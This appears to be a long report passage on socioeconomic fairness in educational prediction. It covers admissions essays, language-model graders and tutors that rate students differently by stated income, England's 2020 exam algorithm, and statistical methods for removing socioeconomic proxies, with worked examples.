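The comparison slightly favours the essays, because 70 topic measurements can capture more about a person than a single SAT score. None of the three predicts a single family's income well. Knowing the topics reduces the typical error in guessing an applicant's income by about 8%, and knowing the SAT score by about 6%. Alvero and colleagues had no data on how admissions officers read the essays, but they showed that a university can't remove the influence of class from its applications by dropping the SAT.

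Essays also contain academic information. Essay topics accounted for 49% of the variation in SAT scores, and for at least a quarter even among applicants in the same income decile. *The topography of thought* reports that application essays that covered more ground predicted higher college grades, including in engineering, nursing and the natural sciences, where students write few essays. This makes it less likely that the essays predicted grades only because professors reward the same style of writing. Family background could still influence both the essays and the grades.

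Polishing the prose of student essays would remove only part of the class difference in their scores. *Content vs. Form* (2026) used a language model to rewrite persuasive essays by American middle and high school students, then predicted how graders would score the new versions. Rewriting raised the predicted scores of low-SES students, but a substantial gap remained. The study attributes most of the original gap to the essays' arguments and evidence, which a writing test is supposed to measure, so much of the gap would remain even if graders ignored style.

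### Language models that know a student's income

Schools now use language models to mark and to teach, and these models may treat a student differently if they are told about her family. *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (2025) describes an early test in which the researcher Warr gave ChatGPT 3.5 identical writing samples with different descriptions of the student. Mentioning a low income or an underperforming public school tended to lower the score. The order of the prompts also changed the scores, so some of the variation was unrelated to class. The model is also now very old.

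Newer experiments mostly concern teaching. For *Compounding Disadvantage* (2026), Gupta, Patil and colleagues invented 100 student profiles for India and 100 for the United States, combining high, middle or low income with characteristics such as gender, disability and type of college. They asked four models, including GPT-4o, to explain the same mathematics and science problems to each student. They also asked the models to choose the most suitable explanation from five levels of difficulty.

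Income had a significant effect in every model and in both countries, with differences of 0.21 to 0.81 standard deviations. The most and least privileged profiles were up to 2.55 school grades apart in reading difficulty, although they differed in much more than income. The experiment didn't measure learning, and a plainly worded explanation is sometimes better, but a low income is a poor reason to assume that a student needs one.

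*EduFair-Bench* (Zhao, Radmehr and colleagues, 2026) examined teaching decisions rather than vocabulary. Five AI tutors, including GPT-5-mini, discussed mathematics, physics and chemistry problems with a small language model playing the student. The tutor's instructions described the student as low-income, middle-class or high-income, while the student model's instructions stayed the same. Another model judged whether the tutor spotted mistakes, avoided giving away the answer, broke the problem into steps, suggested a usable next step and corrected errors in a suitable tone.

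Labels for income and gender produced smaller gaps than labels for first language and immigration. This result is consistent with the experiment on explanations, since a tutor can use simpler words and still ask good questions. Simulated students may also respond to a patronising tutor differently from real ones.

The effect may be larger when a model has little other information about a student. In *Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models* (2026), models acted as school counsellors and rated students described in more or less detail. When given minimal information, they rated low-income students up to 0.59 points lower in graduation planning than someone described only as "a student".

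A school can avoid much of this by withholding a student's income from the model, but her writing may still reveal her background. *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias* (2025) found that when GPT-4o guessed a writer's first-language background from an essay, it was right 75–87% of the time. For some sets of essays, its scoring errors for non-native speakers were larger when it had correctly identified them as non-native. The experiment didn't cover income, which is probably harder to guess, but Alvero and colleagues' results suggest that a model could find some signs of it.

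### England's exam grades in 2020

England's 2020 exam algorithm had no data on family income. The government cancelled that summer's exams because of the pandemic, so Ofqual, the exams regulator, had to find another way to award A-levels. Most English universities use these qualifications for admission. Teachers submitted a grade for every pupil and ranked the pupils in each subject. Ofqual expected the teachers' grades to be too generous, so for large classes it used only the ranking.

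It took the grades that the school's earlier pupils had received in the subject, usually over three years, and adjusted them if this year's pupils had done better or worse in GCSEs, the exams they took at 16. Roughly,

this year's share of each grade = past share + (share expected for this year's pupils − share expected for past pupils).

The expected shares came from how pupils nationally with similar GCSE results had done at A-level. Ofqual then assigned grades in rank order, with some further adjustment to keep national results close to those of earlier years.

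Leila is an invented pupil who ranks first in a chemistry class of 20 at a school with weak results. Her GCSE grades are outstanding, and her teachers expect an A*, the top grade.

| | A* | A | B | C or lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past results at the school | 0% | 5% | 20% | 75% |
| Expected for past pupils | 2% | 8% | 20% | 70% |
| Expected for this year's pupils | 4% | 11% | 22% | 63% |
| Grades available this year | 2% | 8% | 22% | 68% |

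In a class of 20, 2% is less than half a pupil, so nobody gets an A* and Leila gets an A. If 60% of pupils nationally with GCSE results like hers get an A*, her results add only 3 percentage points to the class's expected share, because she is one of 20 pupils. At a school where 30% of pupils usually got an A*, with no change in GCSE results, she could have ranked sixth and still received one.

Leila would have kept her teachers' grade if her class had been tiny. In a class of four, each pupil makes up 25% of the results, so past percentages are a very unreliable guide. Ofqual therefore used the teachers' grades where a school entered about five pupils or fewer, combined them with the calculation for entries of up to about 15, and used the calculation alone above that. This approach was statistically sensible, but it favoured small classes because the teachers' grades were generous. Small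 classes are more common in private schools, which also tend to have strong past results.

The share of A and A* grades rose by 4.7 percentage points at private schools compared with 2019, and by 2.0 points at state comprehensives. At sixth-form and further education colleges, which often have large classes, it rose by 0.3 points. The calculation lowered about 39% of the teachers' grades. It reduced the share of pupils with at least a C by 10.4 points among the poorest third and 8.3 points among the richest third. Ofqual argued that teachers tend to overestimate poorer pupils' results by more. That could justify the difference between the groups, but not lowering the grades of a pupil like Leila, whose own teachers may have been right.

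Pupils received their results on 13 August, and many lost university places. After protests, and a similar reversal in Scotland, the government and Ofqual abandoned the calculated grades on 17 August. Pupils got their teachers' grade, or the calculated one if it was higher. This removed the penalty for attending a weak school but also made grades much more generous. About 38% of grades were A or A*, up from 25% the year before.

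Zwick and her colleague improved forecasts by adding an index of high school SES to grades and SAT scores. The average overestimate fell from 0.12 to 0.09 for Black students and from 0.09 to 0.03 for Latino students. Zwick nevertheless warns against using such a model for admissions, because it would mark applicants down for coming from low-SES schools. She calls this "affirmative action for high-SES children", a phrase from Rothstein.

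### The student's own work and other people's

Leila's case suggests separating evidence about a student's own work from evidence about the people around her. One way to test a feature is to ask whether it would change if other people had performed differently while the student's work stayed the same. If earlier chemistry pupils at Leila's school had done better, she would have received an A*, but her GCSE results would have been much the same. Classroom grades fall in between, because a teacher may mark a student partly by comparison with her classmates.

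The test concerns the information to which a prediction rule applies. The rule itself always relies on other people, since an algorithm learns from earlier students how much a test score matters. But a student can still raise a prediction based on her test score by getting a better score. Leila already ranked first, so learning more chemistry could not have earned her the top grade.

An input isn't fair just because it measures a student's own achievement. If a poor student's school had no qualified mathematics teacher, her low test score is still her own result, but it is also a mediator in the sense used earlier in this report, and the university has to decide whether to hold that disadvantage against her. Even so, her score gives the university much more evidence about what she can do than her school's average does.

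Essays reflect both an applicant's own reasoning and her family's resources. One applicant might write about working out why her telescope produced blurred images, and another about working out why her mother's car wouldn't start. If both consider three causes and rule out two by experiment, a reader who judges the reasoning should rate them equally. A model trained on topics might score the telescope essay higher because past applicants who wrote about astronomy had higher test scores.

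Applicants may also have had help writing their essays. *Qualitative Information in Undergraduate Admissions* (2022) notes that poorer applicants are less likely to get such help, and may have less access to people who can write them strong recommendation letters. Language models could reduce the gap in essay help. Lee, Borchers and colleagues (2026), in *The Digital Divide in Generative AI*, estimated how much AI-generated text appeared in essays from 81,663 applications to a selective American university. In the 2023–24 admissions cycle, the estimate averaged 10% for applicants whose fees the university had waived because of financial need, and 8% for the others.

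AI help doesn't seem to have worked equally well for fee-waiver applicants and others. Among applicants with similar grades and test scores, an essay with an estimated 20% AI text was associated with 33% lower odds of success for fee-waiver applicants and 17% lower odds for the others, compared with essays that showed no sign of AI. Readers may be more suspicious of polished prose from poorer applicants, or the poorer applicants who relied most on AI may have had weaker essays to begin with. Lee and colleagues' data can't separate these explanations, and their method only estimates AI use from word patterns.

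A university that wants essays to be more the applicants' own work could have them write under supervision about a text it supplies. This would prevent outside help and reduce the advantage of having had interesting experiences, though richer students would probably still write stronger arguments on average.

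## Measuring how much of a feature's weight comes from socioeconomic status

A student's essays, her grades and the number of books in her home all contain information about both her and her family. If a school knows the SES of its past students, it can estimate how much of a feature's weight in a model comes from family background. The simplest way is to train the model twice, with and without SES, and compare the feature's weights.

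### The weight with and without SES

Suppose attainment follows this rule:

attainment = 0.10 × books + 0.30 × SES + noise.

Attainment, books and SES are all in standardised units. Among students with the same SES, those with one standard deviation more books at home score 0.10 standard deviations higher in attainment on average. Books and SES correlate at 0.5.

A developer then drops SES and trains the model on books alone. Students with one standard deviation more books have an SES that is 0.5 standard deviations higher on average, so the weight on books rises by 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.15, from 0.10 to 0.25. SES therefore accounts for 60% of the new weight (0.15 out of 0.25).

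Economists call the general version the omitted-variable formula:

weight without SES = weight with SES + (weight on SES × slope of SES on the feature).

The slope is the average increase in SES for each extra unit of the feature, with the model's other features held constant. *Equal Protection Under Algorithms* (Yang and Dobbie, 2020) calls the last term the proxy effect. In the paper's invented example, a model predicts whether defendants will miss a court date. A criminal record adds 71 percentage points to the predicted risk if the model leaves out race, but 54 if it includes race. About a quarter of the weight on criminal records therefore comes from race.

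Evans and colleagues and Friedman and colleagues made the same kind of comparison, but they controlled for other variables as well as SES. The controls removed just over half of the association between books and schooling in the Evans study, and 37% of the weight on SAT scores in the Friedman study.

The formula is arithmetic and holds whether or not the weights measure causal effects, so the remaining 0.10 is not necessarily the effect of owning books.

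The percentage can also be misleading. Suppose a school gives tutoring mainly to poor students, and tutoring raises attainment with a weight of 0.10. If SES has a weight of 0.30 and tutoring correlates with it at −0.4, dropping SES changes tutoring's weight to 0.10 − 0.30 × 0.4 = −0.02, and a useful programme looks slightly harmful. The "borrowed share" would be a meaningless 600%. Publishing both weights is safer than publishing their ratio.

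Small datasets also make the estimate imprecise. With 395 students, as in the Portuguese mathematics file, the 95% confidence interval for a weight of 0.10 would run from about −0.01 to 0.21. Because this interval includes zero, the school couldn't rule out that the whole weight on books came from socioeconomic status.

The comparison is also unreliable when a feature and SES are nearly the same variable. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (2022) describes the usual reasoning, which is that a feature was acting as a proxy if a model relies on it less once the model has the protected attribute. But when two variables are equally useful for prediction, the algorithm can put the weight on either one. In the government cheese example, a model given both cheese and poverty could put all the weight on cheese, and the test would fail to identify it as a proxy.

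### Four models and the gaps they predict

Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, propose a way to keep a contentious feature while removing the part of its weight that comes from SES. They illustrate it with data from an American system that selects unemployed people for help with finding work. In a school, the developer would first train the model with SES included, so that books get a weight of 0.10. The model would then make predictions using the average SES, which is 0 in standardised units, for every student.

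Residualisation also changes the feature itself. It subtracts the number of books that SES predicts (0.5 × SES) and uses only the remainder.

| Model | Prediction | Predicted gap per standard deviation of SES | Variation in attainment accounted for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books and SES | 0.10 × books + 0.30 × SES | 0.35 | 13% |
| Books alone | 0.25 × books | 0.125 | 6% |
| Pope and Sydnor's method | 0.10 × books | 0.05 | 4% |
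| Residualised books | 0.10 × (books − 0.5 × SES) | 0 | Under 1% |

Because SES and books have a correlation of 0.5, a student whose SES is one standard deviation higher has 0.5 standard deviations more books on average. A weight of 0.25 on books therefore produces a gap of 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125.

The model with both variables keeps all the information in them, and its gap of 0.35 is the real gap in attainment. Among students with one standard deviation more books than average, it predicts −0.20 for a student whose SES is one standard deviation below average and 0.40 for a student whose SES is one standard deviation above. These are the best available forecasts.

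The model with books alone predicts 0.25 for both students. Their SES no longer affects the prediction directly, but part of the 0.25 reflects the fact that book owners tend to be well off. Pope and Sydnor's method predicts 0.10 for both, which is the difference associated with owning books among students of the same SES. On average, a gap of 0.05 remains between richer and poorer students because richer students own more books.

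Residualisation also removes that gap, by comparing each student with others of the same SES. The poorer student has far more books than her SES predicts, so she gets 0.15, while the richer student gets 0.05, which reverses their order in the best forecast. The method also requires every new student's SES, whereas Pope and Sydnor's requires SES only for the students in the training data. Residualisation is a simple form of Kusner and colleagues' Level 3.

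Prince and Schwarcz (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, list models that isolate the predictive power of non-suspect variables as one remedy a law could require. They note that training such a model means explicitly discriminating by group, even though its purpose is to stop the effects of discrimination. Yang and Dobbie reply that using race to estimate the weights isn't the kind of classification that equal protection law forbids, because a defendant's own race doesn't affect their score. American schools have less reason to worry about this objection with SES, since the Supreme Court doesn't treat wealth as a suspect classification.

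### When the method changes a decision

In the example, Pope and Sydnor's method shrinks the predicted gap from 0.125 to 0.05 but does not change the ranking, because multiplying the number of books by 0.10 puts students in the same order as multiplying it by 0.25. A school that offers tutoring to the 50 students with the lowest predictions would choose the same 50 with either weight.

The method can change how students rank once the model has a second feature. Suppose the model also uses a quiz score with a weight of 0.20, unrelated to books or SES. One student is a standard deviation above average on books and average on the quiz, and another is the reverse. Without SES in training, the model predicts 0.25 for the first student and 0.20 for the second. With Pope and Sydnor's method, it predicts 0.10 and 0.20, so the student who did better on the quiz moves ahead.

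Decision trees don't have a single weight per feature to correct. Tenev (2024), in *De-Biasing Models of Biased Decisions*, adapts the method by predicting each person's outcome as if they belonged to each group in turn, then averaging the predictions, weighted by group size. To test this on about two million American mortgage applications, he randomly changed some approvals of Hispanic and Latino applicants to denials, raising their denial rate from 9.5% to about 19%, and trained models on the altered decisions.

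A model that did not use ethnicity still denied 17.3% of Hispanic and Latino applicants, because other features partly revealed their ethnicity. Averaging reduced this to 13.5%, which was still well above the original rate.

Averaging works badly when a feature means different things in different groups. Ben, who has no internet at home, recorded 3 hours on the learning platform and got a final mark of 64. The full model could predict his mark exactly, but it would predict 46 for a student with internet and the same hours. If 90% of students have internet at home, Ben's averaged prediction is 0.9 × 46 + 0.1 × 64 = 47.8. Tenev warns of this problem for small groups and also tries giving each person the most favourable prediction for any group. This would raise Ben's prediction to 64, but Ana, who has internet and recorded 8 hours, would get a prediction of 104 instead of 56.

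Tenev also simulated lenders who rejected people for living in heavily Hispanic or Latino neighbourhoods. Taking the most favourable prediction across ethnic groups missed most of this bias, because the lenders had also rejected applicants of other ethnicities in those neighbourhoods. Averaging over county as well as ethnicity worked much better, but it discarded any legitimate predictive information in county. A school would face the same choice if its teachers marked pupils from one housing estate more harshly, regardless of their parents' income.

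### Predicting SES from the other features

Another test doesn't use the label. The auditor trains a model to predict SES from all the features that the school's model uses, then checks its accuracy on students who weren't in the training data. This can show that the features together predict SES even when each one alone predicts it poorly.

Suppose ten features each correlate with SES at 0.3 and are otherwise unrelated to one another. Each accounts for only 9% of the variation in SES, but together they account for about 50%. Each feature contains a little information about SES and a lot of noise, and the noise partly cancels out when a model combines them. Computer scientists call such features redundant encodings.

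Removing features until the rest can't predict SES isn't practical. Yang and Dobbie found that all the commonly used inputs in New York City's pretrial data correlated with race, and the inputs in school records probably all correlate with SES. Correcting the features' weights avoids having to remove them. Yang and Dobbie report that their corrected models substantially reduced the number of Black defendants detained in the New York data, compared with commonly used algorithms.

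A high score shows that the features contain information about SES, but not that the model uses it. Under the omitted-variable formula, a feature gains weight from SES only if it is related to SES and SES still predicts the label when the model's features are held constant. If SES has zero weight in the full model, a feature that correlates with SES at 0.9 gains 0 × 0.9 = 0. Cohausz and colleagues' Colombian data come close to this case.

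A low score also doesn't show that a feature's weight is independent of SES. In the worked example, books account for only 25% of the variation in SES, but 60% of their weight comes from SES.

Some researchers have therefore tried to measure directly whether a model uses a proxy. *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) defines proxy discrimination by what a system uses and offers algorithms to detect and remove it from trained models. Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson do the same for linear regression in *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, where close correlation with the protected attribute is only one of two conditions for being a proxy. An auditor can make a rough check by shuffling a feature's values among students. If the predictions barely change, the model isn't relying on that feature, however much it reveals about the students' families.

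### Comparing predictions of attainment and income

A third approach looks at the finished model's scores. Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, asks whether a model predicts its intended outcome better than an outcome it has no business predicting, such as race. The idea comes from psychology, where a questionnaire for depression should measure depression better than it measures anxiety. With one intended outcome, the test has three steps:

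1. Convert the model's scores into probabilities separately for each outcome. The same score might mean a 60% chance of good grades and a 9% chance of a high family income.
2. Calculate each person's loss, a penalty for giving a low probability to what really happened. With log loss, the penalty is −ln(probability), so a forecast of 50% costs 0.69 and one of 92% costs 0.08 if it comes true.
3. Test whether the losses are significantly larger for the forbidden outcome. If so, the model passes. Otherwise the result is inconclusive.

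Coston applied the test to American law students. The model used entrance scores and undergraduate grades to predict whether a student's first-year law school grades would be above the median. One forbidden outcome was belonging to the highest of five family income categories, which contained about 8% of the students.

The model's AUC was 0.65 for law school grades and 0.54 for high income. AUC is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen person who has the outcome higher than a randomly chosen person who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. By this measure, the model predicted grades modestly and income hardly at all. Yet the test couldn't establish that the model predicted grades better than income. For 92% of the students, the model's loss was lower for income than for grades.

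The rarity of high incomes is enough to explain this result. A model with no information about individual students could give each of them an 8% chance of having a high income and a 50% chance of having above-median grades. Its loss on income would be −ln(0.92), or about 0.08, for the 92% of students outside the top income group, while its loss on grades would be 0.69 for everyone. It would therefore predict income better than grades for 92% of students, the same share that Coston reports.

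A real model with an AUC of 0.65 does a little better on grades, but not by enough to match a loss of 0.08. To do that, it would have to assign a 92% probability to the half of the class in which a student actually finishes.

Coston converts the scores separately for each outcome so that differences in how common the outcomes are won't distort the comparison. This corrects forecasts that are too high or too low on average, but an even split is still harder to forecast than a rare event. A fairer comparison would measure how much lower the model's loss is than that of a constant forecast for the same outcome. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, the two AUCs imply a reduction of about 5% for grades and 0.3% for income. The school could also define "high income" as the top half.

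The results for race need the same caution, since 93% of the students in the data were White. The AUC for race was a worrying 0.89. AUC doesn't depend on how rare a group is, so the model's scores did separate White students from others better than they separated strong students from weak ones. But when Coston trained another model to hide race, the AUC for race fell to 0.64 and the test still gave its worst possible result. The test is a poor guide to whether a correction has worked, because its result didn't reflect this improvement.

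Even when the outcomes are equally common, the test measures something different from the comparison of weights. In the worked example, books correlate with SES at 0.5 and with attainment at 0.25, so a model using books alone is a better measure of SES than of attainment. Pope and Sydnor's version ranks students identically, so it would do no better on the test. A model using residualised books would pass with enough data, even though they account for less than 1% of the variation in attainment. Coston accordingly presents the test as one necessary check among several.

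### Errors in the measure of SES

All these calculations assume that the auditor can measure SES accurately. Suppose instead that only 60% of the variation in the school's measure reflects true SES and the rest is random error, such as students' mistakes about their parents' jobs. The model can then hold only part of SES constant. The weight on books in the model with SES becomes

(0.25 − 0.5 × 0.35 × 0.6) ÷ (1 − 0.5² × 0.6) = 0.145 ÷ 0.85 = 0.17.

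The auditor would conclude that 0.08 of the 0.25 weight on books, or about a third, comes from SES, when the true share is 60%. Books look more independently useful than they are because they still carry information about SES that the flawed measure missed. The flawed measure also makes the corrections less effective. Pope and Sydnor's method would leave a gap of 0.085 instead of 0.05, and residualised predictions would still rise by about 0.03 for each standard deviation of true SES.

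Misclassification causes a similar problem when the measure is a category. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) shows that when analysts infer people's race instead of using the race they report, the estimate for each group mixes the true effects for everyone placed in it. If a school's free meals group includes some better-off families and misses some poor ones, the estimated effect of being poor will similarly mix the effects for poor and better-off families.

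A school can repeat the comparison with several measures, such as parents' occupation, parents' education and free meals, and then with all of them together. If the weight on books keeps falling as the measures improve, the last weight is probably still too high. The measure shouldn't include the feature being tested. PISA's index counts books, so among students with the same index score, those with more books tend to have fewer other advantages.

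### Whether the borrowed part is legitimate

Even with perfect data, people would still have to judge which differences are legitimate, and *Impartial Predictive Modeling* describes an impasse among researchers over that question.

Pope and Sydnor sort inputs into socially acceptable, socially unacceptable and contentious ones. Yang and Dobbie reject this sorting because people would dispute it, and instead treat every proxy effect as unwarranted. But their own example still relies on a judgement about which differences are acceptable. When the model leaves out race, the average predicted risk is 35 percentage points higher for Black defendants than for White defendants. After their correction, the gap is 27 points. They regard this remaining gap as acceptable because Black defendants in the example more often have criminal records, but they concede that biased policing could distort such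 records and that their method doesn't correct for it.

In the school example, the weight on books falls from 0.25 to 0.10 when socioeconomic status is added to the model. The 0.15 difference might exist because richer children have somewhere quiet to study and so learn more, or because teachers give them higher marks for the same work. Both weights would be the same in either case.

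## Circumstance and effort as a test of legitimacy

The theory of equal opportunity divides the causes of a student's results into circumstances, for which she isn't responsible, and effort, for which she is. Differences in results are legitimate if they come from effort and unfair if they come from circumstances. The economist John Roemer, who turned the idea into a method of measurement, wants a person's final condition to depend, as far as possible, only on her effort (Roemer, 2002). Applied to prediction, the rule implies that a fair model's predictions should differ between students only because of differences in their effort.

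*A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models* (2018), which connects this theory to fairness measures for algorithms, uses "effort" to mean every factor for which a person is morally accountable, not just hard work. The theory doesn't specify which factors those are. In *Equality of opportunity*, Roemer and Trannoy (2013) treat the answer as set by each society's own ideas about responsibility.

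### A child who studies less because her home is crowded

Circumstances also influence effort. The philosopher G. A. Cohen discussed a person who grows up poor, finds school hard because he lacks resources, and comes to dislike education. Cohen wouldn't hold him responsible for the low income that follows, but Ronald Dworkin presumably would, because Dworkin thought people were responsible for preferences they identify with.

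Roemer agrees with Cohen and proposes a correction. He groups people with the same circumstances into a "type" and measures each person's effort by her rank within it. By this measure, a child from a crowded home who studies more than 80% of the children in such homes do has made as much effort as a child from a spacious home who ranks equally high among her own type, even if the second child studies three more hours a week. Roemer's reason is that no child chose how much the other children in her type study. *Fairness as Equality of Opportunity* (2021) recommends the same comparison for algorithms that rank candidates.

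*Effort or Circumstances* (Jusot, Tubeuf and Trannoy, 2010) describes a dispute between Roemer and the political philosopher Brian Barry. Roemer had written that Asian children generally work hard at school because their parents press them to, and that this pressure is outside the children's control, so his method gives them no credit for the extra work. Barry replied, in Roemer's paraphrase, that the pressure doesn't make their effort "less admirable and less deserving", and he would reward the work in full, whatever led to it.

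Suppose a test score is 40 points plus 4 for each weekly hour of study, minus 6 if the child's home is crowded, because noise makes study less productive. Children in crowded homes study 5 hours a week on average, other children study 8, and the two groups are the same size. Nadia lives in a crowded home and studies 6 hours a week. Tom's home is not crowded, and he studies 7 hours.

| | Nadia | Tom |
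|---|---|---|
| Actual score | 58 | 68 |
| Barry: equal noise, actual hours | 61 | 65 |
| Roemer: equal noise, hours compared with children in similar homes | 67 | 59 |

Both views correct for the noise. Only Roemer's also corrects for the hours, and it puts Nadia ahead because she studies an hour more than is usual in homes like hers, while Tom studies an hour less. (The table uses distance from the group's average instead of rank, which is simpler and gives the same order here.)

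Barry's objection is weaker for Nadia than for the children in Roemer's example. Barry defends giving children credit for work they have done, whereas the question about Nadia is whether to count the hours she didn't study against her. If the only table is in use until nine every evening, she had little choice about those hours. But if nothing changes at home, Nadia will probably score about 58 again, so 67 is not a forecast.

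Jusot and colleagues add a third view, from the philosopher Adam Swift, who argues that parents pass on advantages partly through intimate family life, which is worth protecting. They apply this view statistically by removing from circumstances whatever correlates with the child's effort. That goes further than Swift's argument, at least for crowding, because he distinguishes family interactions from what parents buy for their children, and a larger flat is something parents buy.

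The choice between the three views made little difference in a French health survey. Circumstances accounted for up to 46% of the variation in self-assessed health, and lifestyle accounted for at most 8%. The share for circumstances changed by only a few percentage points between views. But these shares describe a whole population, and a school that uses predictions has to deal with individual children. The choice can matter for them, since Barry and Roemer put Nadia and Tom in opposite orders.

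### Predicting sixth-grade scores in the Canary Islands

*AI-fairness and equality of opportunity* (Marrero, Marrero and colleagues, 2024) builds a predictor that follows Roemer's position in this dispute. The Canary Islands' evaluation agency tested third-graders in 2015–16, when they were about eight or nine, and again in sixth grade. The study predicts the sixth-grade mathematics score from the third-grade score.

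It lists twelve circumstances:

- for the student, gender
- for the family, each parent's education and occupation, immigrant status, the age at which the child started school, the number of books at home, and whether the child sees adults reading
- for the school, whether it is public or private, whether it is on a capital island, and how many of its teachers change school each year

The results add a thirteenth, overall socioeconomic status. The first equation predicts the third-grade score, Y₃, from the circumstances, C:

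Y₃ = α + β₁C₁ + β₂C₂ + … + v.

The fitted part, Ŷ₃, is the score predicted from the child's circumstances. The remainder, v, is how far her actual score falls above or below that prediction. The study measures inequality of opportunity as the share of variation in Y₃ that circumstances account for.

Father's education makes up 27.5% of the variation in scores that circumstances explain, and books at home 27.4%, followed by mother's education (16.1%), overall socioeconomic status (13.2%) and the age of starting school (6.6%). Each of the others makes up less than 3%. The paper doesn't say how much of the total variation circumstances explain. If it were 20%, father's education would account for 5.5% of the total. The ranking also depends on which other variables are in the equation. Father's occupation makes up only 1.6%, but the equation also includes his education and an overall measure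 of status that probably overlaps with both.

Marrero and colleagues then predict the sixth-grade score, Y₆, with three models:

Model 1: Y₆ = α + β₁Y₃ + ε

Model 2: Y₆ = α + β₁Y₃ + (a weight for each circumstance) + ε

Model 3: Y₆ = α + β₄Ŷ₃ + β₅v + ε

Here ε is the error. Model 3 splits the third-grade score into its two parts and gives each its own weight, which allows two further predictions. The first, α + β₄Ŷ₃, uses only the circumstances. The second replaces Ŷ₃ with its average, so that all children get the same value for circumstances and differ only in v, which Marrero and colleagues call "effort". The second prediction applies residualisation to an earlier test score, and it is the one they consider fair.

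The regression differs from Roemer's method, which ranks children within types. Twelve circumstances with two categories each would make 4,096 types, or about five children per type in a cohort of 20,000, which is too few to rank meaningfully. The regression avoids this problem by assuming that each circumstance adds or subtracts a fixed number of points.

### Children who will struggle and children who will excel

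The study sorts predicted and actual scores into quarters and calculates recall. The table gives the results by mother's education.

| Prediction based on | Lowest quarter, mother without higher education | Lowest quarter, mother with higher education | Top quarter, mother without higher education | Top quarter, mother with higher education |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third-grade score | 53% | 40% | 42% | 58% |
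| Third-grade score and circumstances | 59% | 32% | 35% | 63% |
| Circumstances only | 53% | 3% | 5% | 61% |
| "Effort" only | 43% | 51% | 49% | 47% |

With third-grade scores alone, the model identifies 53% of the children of less educated mothers who will end up in the lowest quarter. The model that uses "effort" alone, which Marrero and colleagues call fair, identifies 43% of them. It identifies 51% of the other children who will end up in the lowest quarter, compared with 40% for the model that uses scores.

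Suppose 1,000 children will finish in the lowest quarter, and 600 of them have mothers without higher education. A list based on third-grade scores would include 318 of these 600 and 160 of the other 400. A list based on "effort" would include 258 of the 600 and 204 of the 400. The second list has 60 fewer disadvantaged children and 44 more better-off children, so the total identified falls from 478 to 462.

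Two invented children show how this happens. Both scored 480 in third grade, when the average was 500. Children in Inés's circumstances averaged 460, so her v is +20. Children in Hugo's averaged 540, so his v is −60. Suppose the sixth-grade average is also 500, and the weights are 0.9 for circumstances and 0.6 for v. The full Model 3 predicts 500 − 36 + 12 = 476 for Inés and 500 + 36 − 36 = 500 for Hugo. The "effort" prediction drops the circumstances term, which leaves 512 for Inés and 464 for Hugo. A school that uses it to tutor children with low predictions will choose Hugo, although Inés is more likely to need tutoring.

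Because v is unrelated to the measured circumstances, the "effort" prediction tends to flag about the same share of each group. It therefore has the same defect as an early-warning system that selects richer and poorer students at equal rates.

In the top quarter, the pattern reverses. Third-grade scores identify 58% of the future high achievers whose mothers have higher education, but only 42% of the other future high achievers. "Effort" identifies 47% and 49%, respectively. If the school used "effort" to award scholarships, it would help able children from less educated families, as Marrero and colleagues intend.

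They regard the ordinary models as unfair in the lowest quarter too, because those models are better at finding disadvantaged children. They write that using these models would probably reduce inequality of opportunity, but through a bad policy that helps the most disadvantaged and leaves the most advantaged worse off. The complaint is partly reasonable, because a struggling child with a graduate mother also needs help, and the model based on third-grade scores misses 60% of such children. But the "effort" version replaces a 13-point gap in recall in favour of disadvantaged children with an 8-point gap in the other direction. A school that wanted equal recall could get it more directly by setting a different threshold for each group, which would put recall for both somewhere between 40% and 53%.

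The study's fairness measure makes the "effort" version look better than this. The study calls the measure "equalized odds", but it is only the recall of the disadvantaged group divided by that of the advantaged group, and it leaves out false positive rates. The paper describes the ratios for "effort" as very close to 1 for every circumstance. But in the lowest quarter, the average ratio, weighted by the importance of each circumstance, is 0.83, compared with 1.29 for third-grade scores. A ratio of 0.83 is equivalent to 1.20 with the groups reversed, so most of the imbalance remains, but in the opposite direction.

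Two inconsistencies make the paper harder to read. According to the text, ratios above 1 favour the advantaged, but the calculation and the paper's summary of its results imply the opposite. The cutoff for books at home is also 1,000 in the table that defines the groups but 100 in the results tables. 100 is more plausible, since few families own 1,000 books.

### The AEQUITAS tests

AEQUITAS, an EU-funded project on fairness in AI, later used the same agency's data to compare residualisation with two other corrections, one that weakens the correlation between the features and the sensitive attributes and one that re-encodes each student's features to conceal group membership. The project's report concludes that residualisation gave the best balance of fairness and accuracy.

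The project then tested the methods on artificial data in which some groups, defined for instance by parental education or household income, were far too small or too large. Residualisation remained the most stable method, but it began to weaken when a group fell below about 5% of the data. Sampling error may explain this, because the method subtracts a group's average, estimated from its members. The agency's scores have a standard deviation of 100, so with 20 children (5% of 400) the standard error of that average is 100 ÷ √20, or about 22 points. With 1,000 children (5% of 20,000) it is about 3 points. If this is the main reason, the number of children matters more than the percentage, and 5% isn't a general limit.

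Missing data may be a larger obstacle. Family questionnaires were missing for between 20% and 40% of students in each year group, and AEQUITAS warns that non-response may be related to low achievement. A school can't subtract the effect of circumstances it doesn't know, so it would have to guess them for many of the children it most wants to find.

The report also treats a model's failure to identify a student who needs help as a threat to her right to education, and as possible indirect discrimination if it happens more often to some groups. On this view, the lowest-quarter results in the Canary study count against residualisation. Most of the standard measures in the AEQUITAS comparison concern selection rates, so they can't detect such failures.

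AEQUITAS also measured disparity among students who are alike in some relevant respect, such as study time. It reports that accounting for study time greatly increased the share of models that passed as fair. The details, in Calegari (2025), in *AI Fairness Compliance*, come from the Portuguese school data with sex as the protected attribute, so they do not concern the Canary Islands or SES.

Calegari trained a model to predict final grades in Portuguese and turned it into 400 yes-or-no classifiers, each with a different threshold. For each classifier, she compared the share of girls among students predicted to fall below the threshold with their share among those predicted to reach it. She counted a classifier as fair if the shares differed by less than 20 percentage points, and only 15% passed. When she made the comparison among students who studied for similar amounts of time and averaged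 the results, 51% passed. When she grouped students by their mother's education instead, none passed.

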